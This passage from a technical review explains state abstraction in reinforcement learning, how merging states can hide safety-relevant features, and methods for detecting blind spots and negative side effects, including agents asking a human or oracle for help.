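Under that condition, a Q-learner's estimate for a bad action may never settle, because it is an average over the merged states and shifts as the agent changes which of them it visits. The best action still ranks first, because the bad action is worse in every merged state and its average therefore can't exceed the best action's value.

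### Why a shared best action is not enough

The eight-state chain belongs in the last row of the table because its merged states share a best action but have different values. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an even smaller example, in which the agent chooses between two actions just twice. The first choice determines whether the agent goes to a high state or a low one, and the second ends the run. Rewards are not discounted.

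| | Take solid | Take dashed |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | earn 0, go to the high state | earn 1, go to the low state |
| In the high state | earn 3 | earn 3 |
| In the low state | earn 0 | earn 1 |

The dashed action is optimal in both the high and low states, so an agent can behave optimally without telling them apart. It takes the solid action, then the dashed action, and earns 3.

Now suppose the description merges the high and low states. The learner has a single value $v$ for whatever follows its first choice, so it values solid at $0+v$ and dashed at $1+v$. Dashed looks better by 1 whatever $v$ is, so the learner takes dashed twice and earns 2. Further experience never corrects this, whereas the learner in the chain returned to the right policy from time to time. A planner makes the same mistake for the same reason.

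*When Do Differences Matter?* (Finton, 2018) separates two kinds of error that merging states can cause. If the merged states need different actions, the agent may act wrongly in one of them. If they have very different values, the agent may act wrongly one step earlier, because it can't tell that one is much better than the other. The aliasing regret counts only the first kind of error, which is why it is zero here.

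As in the chain, a learner that used the total reward from each complete run would choose correctly. Walsh and colleagues noted that methods that search directly among policies may still work when merged states have only their best action in common. Whether a feature is safe to leave out therefore depends partly on how the agent learns.

### Merging states that are only similar

In a realistic environment, two states hardly ever have exactly the same values, so the exact conditions allow little merging. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore merged two states if their optimal action values differed by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. They assumed that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected discounted reward of the optimal policy from state $s$, let $V^{\phi}(s)$ be what the agent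 really earns from there when it follows the policy that is optimal for the merged states, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Then for every state

$$V^*(s)-V^{\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square comes from two separate effects. Merging can shift each estimated action value by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the action that looks best may be worse than the true best by twice that. The agent can then make a mistake of this size at every step, which brings in a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. That factor is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, or its horizon. It is also the largest total reward anyone could earn. With $\varepsilon=0.01$:

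| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Largest possible total | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the last row, the bound is larger than the largest total reward the agent could earn, so it guarantees nothing. The real loss may be far smaller, since this is a worst case. But guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the largest total reward at a discount factor of 0.99 would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0005 or less.

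Abel and colleagues also proved a much weaker bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. It grows with the number of states and the cube of the horizon. For 500 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 9,000, although the agent can earn at most 10. Merging states this way therefore has the strongest guarantee when their rewards and transition probabilities match exactly, but a very weak one when they match only approximately.

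### Enough for reward, too little for safety

All of these results concern expected reward, and a rare disaster can change expected reward by no more than a small $\varepsilon$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a crash eliminates all the agent's future reward, which is at most 10. A 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing then lowers an action's value by at most 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent may merge a state where the action carries that risk with one where it carries none. If the agent takes that risk 1,000 times, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%.

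Even an exact condition such as bisimulation can allow an agent to leave out a feature it needs for safety if the reward ignores the hazard. Jong and Stone tested their methods on a standard problem in which a taxi on a grid of 25 squares collects a passenger from one of four places and takes them to another. The taxi receives a reward of 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every ordinary action. If we added a feature for whether the passenger's door is shut, and an action that shuts it, the rewards and the taxi's movements would be the same whether the door was open or shut. Bisimulation would therefore allow the agent to merge the two cases, and the policy with the highest reward would never shut the door, because doing so loses 1. But the agent would need the feature to follow a safety rule that forbids driving with the door open.

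Wang and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe actions. The risk is clearest in models that learn only what helps them plan for reward, such as MuZero, which plans by searching through a learned model and never reconstructs its observations. Training does little to make such a model store a hazard that rarely changes the score. Checking the plan inside the model does not help either, since a planner can report no violations when the model cannot represent them.

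One repair is to apply the merging condition to safety costs as well as rewards. The taxi would then have to distinguish an open door from a shut one, since driving off has a safety cost only when the door is open. This works only for hazards that someone has assigned a safety cost.

Wang and colleagues call for tests of whether a hazard can be read from a model's internal state, how many hazards that state retains, and whether altering this information changes the agent's decision. Their survey draws on 163 works, but they report that few studies follow the whole chain from a model's prediction to a real consequence. The argument that reward can be a poor guide to safety is sound, but there is therefore little evidence on how often the mismatch between the two leads to harm.

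### Testing the features an agent has

An agent can more easily test whether it could drop a feature it already has than discover that its representation is inadequate. Jong and Stone trained a Q-learner 25 times with every feature included. They then tested whether a single action could be best for all values of a given feature, and treated the feature as irrelevant unless the test rejected this at the 5% level. They needed the repeated runs because one run can mislead. In their two-choice example, one run gave the two actions in the high state estimated values of 3.00 and 2.60, although the true value of both is exactly 3.

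The tests gave the right answers on the taxi problem. When the passenger was waiting in one corner, the destination did not affect the best move anywhere on the grid. When the passenger was on board, it mattered everywhere except in four squares, where driving north is always a good move. But each of the 25 runs took about 75,000 steps, nearly two million in total, for a problem with 500 states. A second method used less data but more computing time. It built a statistical model of the environment from one run, then solved many versions of the environment sampled from that model.

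The destination still affects how long the trip will be, so dropping it before the pickup preserves only the best action. Preserving only the best action can mislead a Q-learner. Jong and Stone therefore applied the smaller description only inside a temporary routine that the agent could choose to start. If the routine worked badly in some state, the agent could learn not to start it there.

These tests have weaknesses that matter more for safety than for reward:

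- They treat a feature as irrelevant until the data show otherwise, so a feature that matters once in 10,000 runs will probably fail to register.
- They can mislead if an engineer applies them to one feature at a time. When two features carry the same information, the agent can drop either one but not both.
- They depend on the tasks in the sample. Walsh and colleagues extended the approach to several training tasks and kept every feature that mattered in any of them, but they warned that the selected features may be insufficient if the samples are few or the new task is unusual.

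Finton's algorithm checks the representation while the agent is still learning. When an action has a surprising result, the agent later returns to that state and tries its actions separately. If the state's preferred actions or value differ too much from those of the typical state in its group, the agent splits the group. In the two-choice example, the high state is worth 3 and the low state 1, so the agent would separate them if the tolerance were strict enough. Finton acknowledges that this method is circular, because the agent needs good value estimates to judge its representation and a good representation to get good estimates. The agent also needs inputs that distinguish the two states, even if its current grouping ignores the difference.

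### Looking for traces of a missing feature

An agent can't run these comparisons on a feature it has never received, but it can test whether its description has the Markov property. One way is to train two models to predict the next observation and reward. The first uses only the current description and action, and the second also uses earlier steps. If the second predicts better on new data, the earlier steps contain useful information that the current description is missing.

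The merged description in the two-choice example fails this test, because dashed gives a reward of 3 if the previous action was solid and 1 if it was dashed. However, the test needs records of dashed being taken after each of these actions. The learner that has settled on taking dashed twice always receives 1 on its second choice, so its recent records would appear Markov. An agent can only find evidence that its description is incomplete if it keeps trying actions it estimates to be worse.

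A state description can fail the test even when the omission is harmless. For example, earlier video frames help predict where the clouds will be in the next one, but a driver doesn't need to know that. A description can also pass when it leaves out something useful. Suppose a hidden coin determines which of two actions is rewarded, and someone flips it again before every step. The history then doesn't help with prediction, so the description passes, but an agent that could see the coin would get more reward.

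Other tests compare two candidate abstractions. Abel and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jiang that weighs the error from merging states that differ against the error from having too little data about each group. In the taxi problem, ignoring the destination until the pickup cuts the number of states from 500 to 200, so the agent has two and a half times as much data per state on average. When data are scarce, the coarser description may well be better, even if it merges some states that need different actions. This is a reasonable way to maximise expected reward, but again the test doesn't check whether the merged states differ in safety.

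### The price of certainty

Huang calls a representation *adequate* if its aliasing regret is zero. In August 2026 he published a result on how much loss an agent must incur to find out whether its representation is adequate. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate environments, one of which is real. For every candidate, it knows the loss from each action, the probabilities of the observations that follow, and whether the representation would be adequate. It acts until it is ready to answer, and its answer may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

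Let $g(a)$ be the loss from action $a$ in the real environment, and let $d_j(a)$ be the average evidence that one use of $a$ provides against candidate $j$ (formally a Kullback–Leibler divergence). Let $n_a$ be how much the agent uses each action. Define

$$C=\min_{n\ge0}\sum_a g(a)\,n_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a n_a\,d_j(a)\ge1$$

for every candidate $j$ in which the answer would be the opposite. In other words, $C$ is the lowest price of one unit of evidence against all of those candidates. Under some technical conditions, the smallest achievable expected loss is about $C\ln(1/\delta)$ when $\delta$ is small.

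For example, suppose only one candidate has the opposite answer. A careful inspection costs 2 and gives 0.5 units of evidence, while ordinary work costs 0.1 and gives 0.01 units. Evidence costs 4 per unit through inspection and 10 per unit through ordinary work, so the agent should inspect, and $C$ is 4. Reaching an error rate of 1% costs about 18 and reaching 0.01% costs about 37, so once the agent can get evidence, it can make errors 100 times rarer for about twice the cost.

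The method's assumptions are demanding. If the designer never thought of ambulances, no candidate world on the list will contain one, and the agent could certify its representation as adequate even though the actual world isn't on the list. The agent must also keep its full log of observations and actions for the test, even if the representation it is testing discards most of them. Huang therefore presents the method as certification within a known model, not as a general test for learned representations.

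The agent also receives no feedback on its losses in this setting. If the list includes a pair like the two environments Huang constructed, which differ only in their losses, the agent can't reliably distinguish them, however many actions it takes. More generally, if the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate from a given log is $(1-D)/2$, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of logs under the two answers. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no log could occur under both answers. At $D=0.6$, the agent is wrong at least 20% of the time.

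Adding losses to the log may not be enough. Huang points out that the agent must also be able to estimate the losses of the actions it didn't take. A car that always drives on might record a large loss once in 1,000 scenes, but it would have no record of what the loss would have been if it had pulled over.

Huang also calculated what a perfect outside check would be worth. He assumed that the agent already has a suitable fallback rule and that it loses the same amount $r$ per decision whichever rule it wrongly chooses. Over the next $T$ decisions, the check is worth $\tfrac12Tr(1-D)$. For 10,000 decisions and $r=0.1$, that is 500 if the log is useless ($D=0$) and 100 if $D$ is 0.8. The check has to come from a source with information the agent lacks, such as an oracle (a person or system that sees the full state and can judge the agent's actions).

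## Game-playing agents that could not see which objects were dangerous

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used an oracle to find where an agent's state representation leaves out something dangerous. They trained agents on simple versions of two video games, then moved them to versions that stood in for the real world and included a new hazard for which the agents had no feature.

In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down the screen, and the agent moves a paddle left or right, or holds it still, to catch the fruit. The agent receives three numbers, $[x_p, x_f, y_f]$, which give the horizontal position of the paddle and the horizontal and vertical positions of the fruit. In training, the reward at each step is $W-|x_p-x_f|$, where $W$ is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get underneath every fruit. In the changed game, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of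 the fruit on the right half is bad. The reward for a bad fruit is $|x_p-x_f|$, which increases as the paddle moves away, and being directly underneath one brings a penalty of −100.

In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe by flying up or letting gravity pull it down. The agent's state description is $[y_t, y_b, y_a, v_a, \Delta x]$: the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and its horizontal distance from the pipes. The agent earns 10 for getting past a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height. It therefore learns to fly high and swoop down when the gap is low. In the changed game, some pipes are steel and others copper. Copper pipes near the ground can cause strong winds, so the agent now earns 0.1 for approaching them low and loses 100 for flying high. The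 state description does not include the pipe's material.

Both games therefore contain action conflicts. In Catcher, for example, a good fruit and a bad fruit in the same place produce the same three numbers.

### One bad state is enough

Let $A(s,a)$ be 0 if the oracle accepts action $a$ in state $s$ and 1 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_{\text{sim}}(u)$ be the action that the agent learned in training for description $u$. The description is a *blind spot* if

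$$\exists\, s\in H_u:\quad A\big(s,\pi_{\text{sim}}(u)\big)=1,$$

where $H_u$ is the cell of states that share the description. In words, the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like this to the agent.

Unlike an action conflict, a blind spot depends on what the agent does. In Catcher, an agent that kept a moderate distance from every fruit might have no blind spots if the oracle accepted that as tolerable, although the conflict between good and bad fruit would remain. A badly trained agent can also have a blind spot in a cell with no conflict, because its action is wrong in every state there. Unlike aliasing regret, the definition of a blind spot ignores probability, so even a danger that occurs once in a million states makes a description a blind spot.

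The number of blind spots an agent has also depends on how strict the oracle is. The researchers built their oracle by training a second agent that could see the missing feature and measuring how much worse each action was than the best one. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted the mildest 95% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the mildest 70% in FlappyBird.

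### Why good labels never prove safety

The oracle can give feedback through *corrections* or *demonstrations*. With corrections, the oracle watches the agent play and steps in when the agent is about to do something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the oracle plays, and the agent compares each of the oracle's actions with the one it would have taken. Demonstrations usually take less effort because nobody has to monitor the agent constantly.

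Either way, the agent gets a list of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels for each description, and these labels are unreliable for two reasons. The first is *state representation noise*. The oracle judges a full state, but the agent can only record the judgement under its own description, so labels for good and bad fruit end up on the same list. The second, *action mismatch noise*, affects demonstrations. If the oracle moves left where the agent would have stayed still, the agent records an "unacceptable" label, although both actions may have been fine.

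With corrections, a single "unacceptable" label proves that a description is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad state. "Acceptable" labels can't rule out a blind spot, because the next state with the same description may be dangerous.

Suppose the agent collects 300 "acceptable" labels for one description, from states drawn at random from its cell. If a share $q$ of the cell were dangerous, the chance of drawing no dangerous states would be $(1-q)^{300}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, 300 "acceptable" labels rule out only dangerous shares above about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, and no finite number lowers it to zero. These bounds hold only if the states are sampled at random. Demonstrations and corrections follow somebody's path through the game, so they can miss part of a cell no matter how many labels they supply.

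### From labels to a request for help

A majority vote, the obvious way to combine the labels, misses situations that are only sometimes dangerous. If a system acts correctly nine times out of ten in such a situation, the vote will label the situation safe, as Matheson (2019) explained in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for combining reports from observers who make mistakes. It starts by taking the share of "unacceptable" labels for each description as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot. It then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

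1. From the current guesses, estimate the overall share $\alpha_j$ of descriptions in each class $j$ (safe or blind spot), and the rate $\Psi_{jm}$ at which descriptions in class $j$ receive label $m$.
2. Revise the guess for each description $i$, using the number $n_{im}$ of labels of each kind that it has received:

$$P(i\text{ is in class }j)\;\propto\;\alpha_j\prod_m \Psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}.$$

For corrections, the researchers fixed the rate of "unacceptable" labels in safe descriptions at zero. Suppose the algorithm estimates that 20% of descriptions are blind spots, and that blind spots receive an "unacceptable" label 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) It then reaches the following conclusions:

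| Labels for a description | Probability that it is a blind spot |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| 10 acceptable | 8% |
| 30 acceptable | 1% |
| 9 acceptable, 1 unacceptable | 100% |

The confidence in the third row is too high if some dangers are much rarer than others, because the algorithm uses a single label rate for all blind spots. If a danger occurs once in 1,000 states, there is still a 97% chance of getting 30 "acceptable" labels in a row, so such a run is hardly evidence of safety.

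The agent also needs predictions for descriptions without labels. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots from the features the agent does have. Since blind spots are rare, a classifier can be right nearly all the time by calling everything safe. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples until both classes were equally common in the training data. This oversampling makes a classifier predict too many blind spots, so they calibrated it on a held-out 30% of the data. They chose a cut-off at which the share of predicted blind spots matched the Dawid-Skene algorithm's estimate.

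During play, the agent follows its own policy until it reaches a description above the cut-off. It then queries the oracle for the best action, takes that action, and continues.

### What asking achieved

These are the FlappyBird results:

| When the agent asks | Score, lenient oracle | Steps on which it asks | Score, strict oracle | Steps on which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
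| Never | −316 | 0% | −319 | 0% |
| Model trained on corrections | −125 | 14% | −147 | 21% |
| Model trained on demonstrations | −186 | 23% | −198 | 20% |
| Model trained on reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% | −151 | 25% |

In the last row, the agent asked the oracle after each demonstration whether its own action would have been acceptable wherever it differed from the oracle's. This removes the action mismatch noise.

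With a lenient oracle, the model trained on corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. But its score of −125 was still worse than a single −100 penalty, so the bird was not flying safely. The researchers had weighted missed blind spots and unnecessary questions equally, and they noted that a different cut-off could raise the score if the agent asked more questions.

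The Catcher experiments also measured how well each model identified blind spots, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged descriptions that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. With a lenient oracle, on descriptions for which the agent had labels, models scored 0.64 using corrections, 0.21 using demonstrations and 0.08 using reviewed demonstrations. They scored above 0.8 using labels from randomly chosen states, but no human teacher would give feedback that way.

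Demonstrations did so badly because a good player moves away from bad fruit early, so its demonstrations include many states at a safe distance from bad fruit but none directly underneath it. The agent assumes every fruit is good and heads straight into those missing states. A more skilful demonstrator makes this worse because it stays even further from the states where the agent makes its worst mistakes. Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they provide labels closer to the danger. This advantage disappeared with a strict oracle, and both kinds of feedback scored about 0.48, because an overseer who corrects every departure from the best action keeps the agent on much the same path as a demonstrator would.

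Reviewing the demonstrations made them less useful, even though it only replaced doubtful labels with correct ones, because it removed false alarms that had been protecting the agent. Without a review, the Catcher agent flagged many harmless states far from any bad fruit and asked for help there, and the oracle steered it away long before there was any danger. After the review reclassified those states as safe, the agent moved towards the fruit without asking, into states for which it had no labels. In FlappyBird, the same thing happened at the start of the approach to a copper pipe, and the agent scored lower than if it had never asked for help.

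### Better labels and worse scores

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the work, reports that corrections have a milder version of the same problem. The overseer turns the agent away before it reaches the worst states, so an agent that starts a game next to one of them has never learned to ask for help there. The researchers therefore estimated how each action changes the agent's description and copied every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward, to the descriptions the agent would have reached if nobody had stopped it. In Catcher, this worked about as well as collecting labels by letting the agent run into the danger, and it also raised the score in FlappyBird. The method can mislabel some safe descriptions as blind spots, which the researchers considered an acceptable tradeoff.

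They also tried a less skilful demonstrator, which picked at random among the acceptable actions. This raised the Dawid-Skene algorithm's accuracy in Catcher from 48% to 93% with 50,000 labels. The earlier demonstrator had always agreed with the agent in some safe states but often disagreed with it in others, and the algorithm had mistaken those others for blind spots. Because the new demonstrator varied its actions everywhere, the safe states looked more alike.

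Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the threshold for asking, so the agent asked on 15% of steps instead of 29%. The journal paper's abstract reports that relaxing the assumption of a perfect oracle and a perfectly trained agent improved the models' performance. The models did get better at finding blind spots, but the reward with both imperfections was 17.7, still well below 44.9. An agent can identify its blind spots more accurately and still perform worse if it sets the threshold for asking too high.

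The researchers partly solved the problem by using a third of the labels on skilful demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots are, and the rest on varied demonstrations, to locate the blind spots. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also improved the scores in both games.

### When visible features give no clue

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can already observe. Catcher meets this assumption by design, because bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen and the state description includes the fruit's position. The classifier can therefore learn to flag the right half as risky without information about the type of fruit.

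An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters where bad fruit can fall. One fruit in 100 is bad, catching a bad one loses the agent 100 points, and missing a good one loses it 5. In one case bad fruit can fall anywhere, and in the other it falls only in a narrow strip that receives a tenth of all the fruit.

| | Bad fruit anywhere | Bad fruit only in the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fruit is bad, where it can be | 1% | 10% |
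| Average cost of catching there | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of avoiding there | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| Questions needed per bad fruit | 100 | 10 |

If bad fruit can fall anywhere, the agent can't tell from the visible features where the danger is. It can ask about every fruit, about none, or about a random share, in which case it identifies only a matching share of the bad ones. Retraining doesn't help, because catching is still the best single action and the agent already does that.

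In the second case, retraining helps a little. The agent learns to avoid everything in the strip, which cuts its average loss over all fruit from 1 to 0.45. But it also misses every good fruit there, and further training can't change that because the policy must still choose one action for each description. Asking the oracle removes the remaining loss because its answer depends on the type of fruit, so each question in effect supplies the missing observation for one moment. A question is worth asking if its penalty is smaller than the loss it prevents, which is 1 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

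Most real correlations will be partial. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances. A car could learn to hand over control in those cases, but it would keep driving in the other 70%. Another reason they gave for learning blind spots instead of a new policy is that finding the right action everywhere can take far more data than finding where the current action is risky.

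### Helpers with blind spots of their own

No human took part in these experiments. The oracle was a program that had complete information, was not subject to fatigue and answered instantly. The journal version lists tests with real people and with larger, continuous state descriptions as future work. It also notes that people react slowly, so a correction may arrive after the action it was meant for.

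The helper in the 2019 work was still simulated, but it was no longer assumed to be perfect. In a highway driving game, the agent had never encountered an ambulance in training, and the simulated human had no experience of trucks. The agent's sensors could detect ambulances, but it had learned in training to ignore that feature because it never mattered in the simulator.

The agent first looked for features it had been ignoring that helped predict the human's actions. If it disagreed with the human in a state with one of those features, it counted the disagreement as a sign of its own blind spot. To find the human's blind spots, it predicted what the human would do in the simulator and checked how much worse that was than its own choice. At every step, whichever of the two had the lower predicted risk took control.

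Together, the agent and the human scored far more than either did alone, and nearly as much as an ideal hand-over rule trained in the real environment. Choosing the features carefully was essential. Trees were green in the simulator but red in the real environment, and when the researchers skipped feature selection, the agent associated red trees with its own blind spots and left the human in control the whole time. The method doesn't cover situations in which both partners have a blind spot, where handing over control wouldn't help.

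An agent shouldn't assume that a helper knows more than it does. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) provides a way to check by taking cases that look the same to an algorithm and testing whether an expert's judgements still carry information about the outcomes. If they don't, the expert can't improve the predictions for those cases. In the paper's experiments, algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement still improved the predictions for some identifiable groups of cases.

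According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), even if a mentor can always avoid disaster, any algorithm will in general either need excessive supervision or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. With extra restrictions on the mentor's policy, an agent can stay safe while its rate of asking for help falls to zero over time. This result relies on advice for one input carrying over to similar inputs. Merged states can break that assumption, because two identical inputs may need opposite actions.

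Later experiments suggest that deciding when to ask for help is still hard. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that decide at each step whether to act themselves or let an expert take over. The agents trained without access to the expert and then faced unfamiliar tasks. Across 19 environments, none of the 23 methods was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule that the researchers obtained by training directly under the test conditions.

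Two robotics projects address parts of this problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the usefulness of help as a hidden part of the state and trains the robot to predict it from its current situation and the results of earlier requests. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot works out which features its teacher's demonstrations covered poorly and requests more demonstrations about those. This could help a robot that can recognise bad fruit but has not been taught about it, though a robot with no feature for the type of fruit could not identify it as something to ask about.

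### Inferring from behaviour what an agent cannot see

Some systematic failures come from an irrelevant object rather than a missing feature. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses "blind spot" for places where such an object makes a robot more likely to fail at handling its target. Its search for these places divides the work area into a grid and runs the robot several times with the object in each square.

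An engineer who sees only the mistakes therefore needs a way to tell their causes apart. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for this, the Generative Error Model (GEM). In GEM, an observer who knows the full state and the best policy watches an actor, which may be a program or a person. The basic idea is that carelessness produces mistakes everywhere, while a missing feature produces them only where that feature matters. For example, an agent that treats every object as green will make the same mistake with every red one.

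GEM considers each possible set $b$ of hidden features and each possible rate $\eta$ of random slips, and calculates how well they explain the observed actions $D$:

$$P(b,\eta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i\sum_s P(s\mid o_i)\,\pi^*(a_i\mid s,\eta).$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th state with the features in $b$ removed, $s$ is a state the actor might believe it is in, and $\pi^*(a_i\mid s,\eta)$ is the probability of the observed action if the actor behaves optimally for $s$ apart from slips.

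The researchers first tested GEM on an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a grid of 100 squares. The agent couldn't see colour, and it acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observed actions, GEM assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was hidden and both distances were visible, but it overestimated the rate of random actions, or slips, at 40%. Allowing for slips was still useful. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed the assumed slip rate at 1%, GEM inferred from the extra mistakes that the agent had blind spots it didn't have.

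The second test used real people, who had two minutes to memorise three recipes and then made 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where the salt and the sugar looked identical. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, about 7% were mix-ups of salt and sugar, and about 17% were errors with other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient. GEM identified exactly the right pair of hidden ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. The researchers had made the task easier by limiting GEM to at most three hidden ingredients.

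Part of the difficulty is that a blind spot with a few slips can produce much the same record as many slips alone. GEM also depends on an observer whose own description is complete. If the observer couldn't tell salt from sugar either, neither ingredient could appear on the list of candidates.

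## Robots that damage what their model leaves out

A robot can do its task well and still cause harm that its model leaves out. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) studied how such a robot might learn about the damage once it is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) expanded the work and illustrated it with a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model covers everything that affects how long this takes, but not what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. If the fastest route crosses the rug, the robot will take that route and dirty the rug.

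This is the best plan in the planner's model, so the planner hasn't made a mistake. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the dirty rug a *negative side effect*, an undesired effect of the robot's actions that its model does not include.

### A missing feature or a missing penalty

Two omissions could lead to the dirty rug. The robot's description may leave out the type of floor, so that pushing a box over a rug looks the same as pushing it over bare floor. Or the description may include the type of floor, but the robot has no penalty for dirtying a rug. Adding a penalty solves only the second problem, because the robot can't apply it to rugs if it can't distinguish them from bare floor.

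Suppose the direct route takes 20 pushes, four of them over the rug, and the route around the rug takes 22. Each push over the rug damages it and carries a penalty of 10, the value Saisubramanian and colleagues used for severe side effects. (The other numbers are invented.) The robot learns from feedback on a sample of pushes, a tenth of which were over the rug. If it can't tell the surfaces apart, it can learn only the average penalty per push, which is 1.

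| | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damage | 40 | 0 |
| Predicted damage, with surface type | 40 | 0 |
| Predicted damage, without surface type | 20 | 22 |

When the model leaves out the surface type, going around the rug looks more harmful because it involves more pushing. The learned penalty therefore favours the route across the rug, and further feedback only makes the estimate of 1 more precise.

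The robot's position could substitute for the surface type as long as the rug stays where it is. But a penalty tied to a position won't help in another room, or after somebody moves the rug.

### Learning the penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues' remedy is for a missing penalty. As Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, stated, it assumes that the side effects correlate with features the robot already has. It has three steps:

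1. The robot collects feedback on its actions from an oracle, or tries actions in a simulator that reports the penalties.
2. It trains a random forest on this feedback to predict the penalty in situations it has no feedback for.
3. It makes a new plan that keeps the predicted damage as low as possible without exceeding a set allowance of extra task cost, called the *slack*.

The planner finds the smallest slack that avoids all damage by solving the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action forbidden, and taking the difference in cost. In the rug example, the slack is 2 pushes, or 10% of the task cost. If the rug covers the whole floor, no harmless plan exists, so the user has to set the slack.

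The method gives the task priority, and it will use all the allowed slack even for a small benefit. In one of the researchers' examples, the robot could avoid all damage with a slack of 50% of the task cost, but 25% would leave an expected penalty of only 3. The researchers limited the method to side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety, so it isn't a way to trade journey time against the risk of hitting someone.

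The tests used simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares, with five layouts for the box-pushing task and five for a driving task. The driver could cross each square slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle had a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby. In both tasks, the robot's description included the features it needed, such as the surface type or the presence of a puddle, but not the penalty.

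About 500 answers on randomly chosen actions reduced the damage considerably, whether the oracle gave exact penalties or only rejected every harmful action. Corrections also worked well with little feedback. Demonstrations didn't always minimise the damage, even when the researchers increased the feedback to as many as 7,000 queries. The slack needed to avoid all damage was typically within 15% of the task cost.

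The researchers then removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's description, and removed puddles and pedestrians from the driver's. The robots now received conflicting feedback about situations that looked the same to them, and they became worse at avoiding damage. The driver could have avoided every splash by driving slowly everywhere, but that would have doubled its cost. A slack of 15% would allow slow driving on only 15% of the squares, and the robot could not tell which ones had puddles.

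### Changing the room instead of the robot

Another remedy is to remove the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a method in which a helper, normally a person, watches sample runs and chooses the change to the room with the largest net benefit. The net benefit is the reduction in damage minus a penalty for making the change. If rolling up the rug has a penalty of 5 and reduces damage by 40, the net benefit is 35. With the rug gone, the robot can take its direct route.

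Having a helper rearrange the room does not depend on what the robot's model includes, because the helper supplies the missing knowledge. It also works when the robot has no harmless route. However, the room must be one that people can rearrange, and the helper must be able to predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports surveys about a cleaning robot that sprays the walls and a self-driving car that gives a rough ride, with 183 valid responses for each. Respondents were generally willing to help, whether by giving feedback or by rearranging the environment.

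### When a person's answers look inconsistent

Conflicting feedback can also be useful, because it suggests that the robot's description is missing something. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) used such feedback to let a robot repair its own description. The robot is a *competence-aware system*, which chooses how much human involvement each action needs. It can act alone, act under the supervision of a person who can override it, ask for approval first, or leave the action to the person. It learns to predict the person's responses and plans accordingly.

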